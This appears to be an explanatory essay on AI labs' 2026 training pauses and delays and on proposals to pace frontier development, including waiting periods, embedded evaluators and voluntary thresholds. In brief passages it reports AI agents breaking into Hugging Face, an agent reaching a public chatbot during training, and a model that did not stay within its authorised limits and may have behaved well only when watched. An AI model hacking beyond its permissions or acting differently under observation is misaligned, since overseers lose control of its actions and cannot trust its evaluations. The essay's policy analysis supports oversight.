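OpenAI stopped some of its training in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face and it assessed Astra's skill at hacking. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. Many research jobs involving Astra or hacking also stopped. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said staff would have to wait as long as it took to meet the new security requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards.

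OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. They added that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

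OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra, though getting a later version may have made up for some of the wait.

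All three decisions followed problems with OpenAI's own models. They show that the company would accept some delay after a failure, even with Anthropic close behind. They are weaker evidence that it would slow down as a precaution, since carrying on could have led to another breach, and a lawsuit or government order could have hurt the company more than the pause.

### Why did Anthropic delay its next model?

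On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour follows its developers' intentions. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

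Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and was moving more than 100 others. It began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it reviewed its training data. It had also searched its internal systems for weaknesses and found more than 18,000 problems, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

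Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over Chinese developers. Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks, because it continued small-scale research during the delay and can use the results when pretraining begins.

Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq earlier in November, and they rose on the day of the announcement. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* gives a rise of about 9%, while Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* gives 5%, both citing CNBC. But the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because Amodei's essay announcing it also contained good commercial news. He wrote that Anthropic was using Claude to build software it had previously bought, and shares in several software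 companies fell.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary caution than OpenAI's pauses, if Amodei's account of the reasons is complete. But the timing was convenient, because Anthropic had just released two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and a new Congress that might regulate the industry was due to meet in January.

### Did rivals gain from the delays?

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents. One commentator contrasted these releases with Amodei's call for restraint and complained that Google wasn't slowing down. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had said in September that Amodei's first essay pointed in the right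 direction.

Google limited early access to one of these models, Gemini 4 Carbon, but its own researchers could still use it to develop the next one.

OpenAI led Anthropic by about seven weeks on Epoch's index in the early autumn, but that lead had disappeared by late November. OpenAI's pauses may have helped Anthropic catch up, though the change is well within the index's margin of error.

The October and November releases are also a poor test, since developers had probably trained much of what they released before the pauses began. The effect of Anthropic's delay will show only when its next model comes out in 2027. If Google or OpenAI then has a clear lead, people will blame the delay, although a better design or more chips could produce the same lead.

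### How much does a waiting period slow a developer?

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may not use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones, but they may use it for safety and security work once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

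A wait doesn't stop research, because the developer can go on using its previous model. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. A wait of w days then loses

w × (s − 1)

days of progress, measured at the old model's pace.

| Wait | s = 1.2 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 14 days | 56 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 60 days | 240 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 90 days | 360 days |

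If each point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by 9%, the rough figure given earlier, a model five points better would make research about 1.5 times as fast. A 14-day wait would then lose about a week of progress, and a 90-day wait about seven weeks.

Under the rule, a developer would therefore lose little progress while AI adds little to research, but a great deal if a new model sharply speeds research up. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A wait also limits how often a model can help build its successor. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four.

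For the same reason, the temptation to cheat would grow as AI improved. At s = 5, a rival that ignored a 90-day wait would gain almost a year of progress on a developer that obeyed it, each time both produced a new model. A developer might also use a nearly finished model before the waiting period began, unless the law covered early versions too.

### What does Amodei want from governments?

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants Congress to apply to developers at or near the frontier:

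1. Developers must assess the risks before they begin training a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test models and audit developers. The authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators must work inside each company with access close to that of employees.
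4. Developers must wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Developers must meet safety and security standards that rise with a model's capabilities, and the authorities could stop training or release if they don't.

Amodei welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on similar steps. But he argues that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

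A law of this kind would remove much of an American rival's reason to cut corners, because every developer at the frontier would have to accept similar delays. The evaluators would help most with the fear that a company is making hidden progress. A developer that waits 90 days can't see whether its competitor is waiting too, but an evaluator in the competitor's offices can. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, quick detection of this kind lets both sides stop. Six researchers from METR have worked inside Anthropic on these terms since mid-October.

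The fourth and fifth principles deal with different failures. Under the fifth, a developer that can prove its model safe loses almost no time, while one that can't has to wait until it can. This works only if the tests are good, and tests of Astra couldn't show whether its good behavior depended on detecting that it was being watched. The fourth principle's fixed wait slows everyone by the same number of days, including developers whose models are safe, but gives people time to study a model even when the tests have missed something.

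None of the five principles binds a Chinese developer. Amodei therefore also wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres, and act against distillation. These measures can slow a rival that never agreed to slow down, and they could also hamper a covert project in China, which would need chips. The five principles would do much less against a covert project in any country, because its owners wouldn't report their training runs or invite evaluators in.

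Amodei relies on diplomacy to address that problem. In September he outlined four levels of international agreement, according to NDTV Profit: bans on dangerous uses such as developing biological weapons, mandatory safety assessments before release, limits on AI's ability to improve itself, and wider limits on the pace of development. He thinks the first two are more achievable than a global slowdown, because a government that secretly broke a slowdown agreement could shift the balance of power.

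### What do OpenAI and the employees want?

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve. To pass each agreed capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first threshold, it would have to show that it could monitor its model reliably.

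Their main argument is that shared standards would let a company be careful without falling behind less careful ones. However, Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* points out that the post doesn't mention laws or action by the American government. In September, OpenAI had promised to build voluntary standards "with or without government support". If the standards remain voluntary, the rival that would gain most by ignoring them is the least likely to sign up.

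OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. It published perplexity scores for its own models in November, but InfoCom notes that it calculated them on private code, so outsiders can't check them. Because perplexity covers only pretraining, a developer close to a threshold could focus on reinforcement learning and make its model more capable without improving its score, and the other tests would have to detect this.

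A common measure could still help rivals that want to cooperate. If an independent body ran the same test on every developer's newest internal model, each company would know how advanced the others' models were, and a company that had stopped development could prove it. According to the race models, this knowledge might also make two very close rivals less careful. The test would reveal nothing about covert projects, whose developers would have no reason to take part.

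The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the chief scientist of Meta AI, so the statement had support at the top of several competing companies.

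According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, another signatory, said the slowdown he and others had in mind would be temporary and progress would still be much faster than it was at the time. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

The statement is only a call for tools, so by itself it does little to change a rival's incentives. But it addresses a problem the other proposals leave unsolved. A government would need ways to count chips and check how data centres use them before it could trust a foreign government to slow down, or hope to find a hidden project. Plan A depends on the same tools.

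In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* adds that the company wanted a credible way for each lab to show that it had really slowed. A covert project could defeat the purpose of these requirements even if every known developer met them.

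### Can a careful company improve its rivals without a law?

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect on customers.

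The evidence for this is Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026, cited earlier as thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can lead by example from second place, though less powerfully. If so, a company that wants to spread good practice has less reason to stay at the front and speed up everyone else.

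Competition for recruits can influence only rivals that want to hire the same people. It gives an American company a reason to match Anthropic, and it might affect a Chinese company that hires abroad. A covert project recruits in secret and may choose people for loyalty.

### How good are the objections to pacing?

Many critics suspect self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was then ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June call for a pause came days after it reportedly filed for that sale.

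A proposal can serve its author and still be sound, so a better test of a company that calls for a slowdown is whether it slows down before a law forces it to. David Sacks set that test in September, when he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their appeals were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning control of the rules by the companies those rules are supposed to restrain. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay. This partly meets his challenge, though 14 days is a much shorter wait than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants a law to impose on everyone.

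Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is harder to answer. He writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff they work beside will eventually apply to join them, while matching those salaries will require money from someone who may have invested in the industry. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. Bank supervisors can work inside banks, he argues, because the government backs them with the threat of heavy fines. Amodei's November proposal would answer much of this objection by making evaluators compulsory and letting the authorities block a model, but it remains unclear who would pay the evaluators.

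Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, fears the regulator more than the companies. He objects that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks that rules written for companies with many lawyers will keep newcomers out. The rules would cover only developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be unaffected. But for a newcomer that reached the frontier, the fixed costs would take up a larger share of its budget. The $25 million a year that Astral Codex Ten allows for testing is 0.1% of a $25 billion training budget and 5% of a $500 million one. A regulator could reduce this burden by paying for the tests itself.

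In Washington, the most influential objection to slowing down is that China will catch up. President Trump has used it to argue for lighter rules. Amodei argues that tighter chip controls would give American developers more room to slow down, and Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. The earlier evidence on China supports their view for delays of a few months, such as Anthropic's. It gives less support to an annual series of 90-day waits if AI has begun to speed up research several times over, because each wait would then use up much more than 90 days of the lead.

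Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's November essay by promoting a bill he has written with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Under a ban, American developers would not have to choose between care and speed, since none could lawfully build such a system. But a foreign developer or a covert project would have no American competitor, and much more time to catch up than a 90-day wait would allow.
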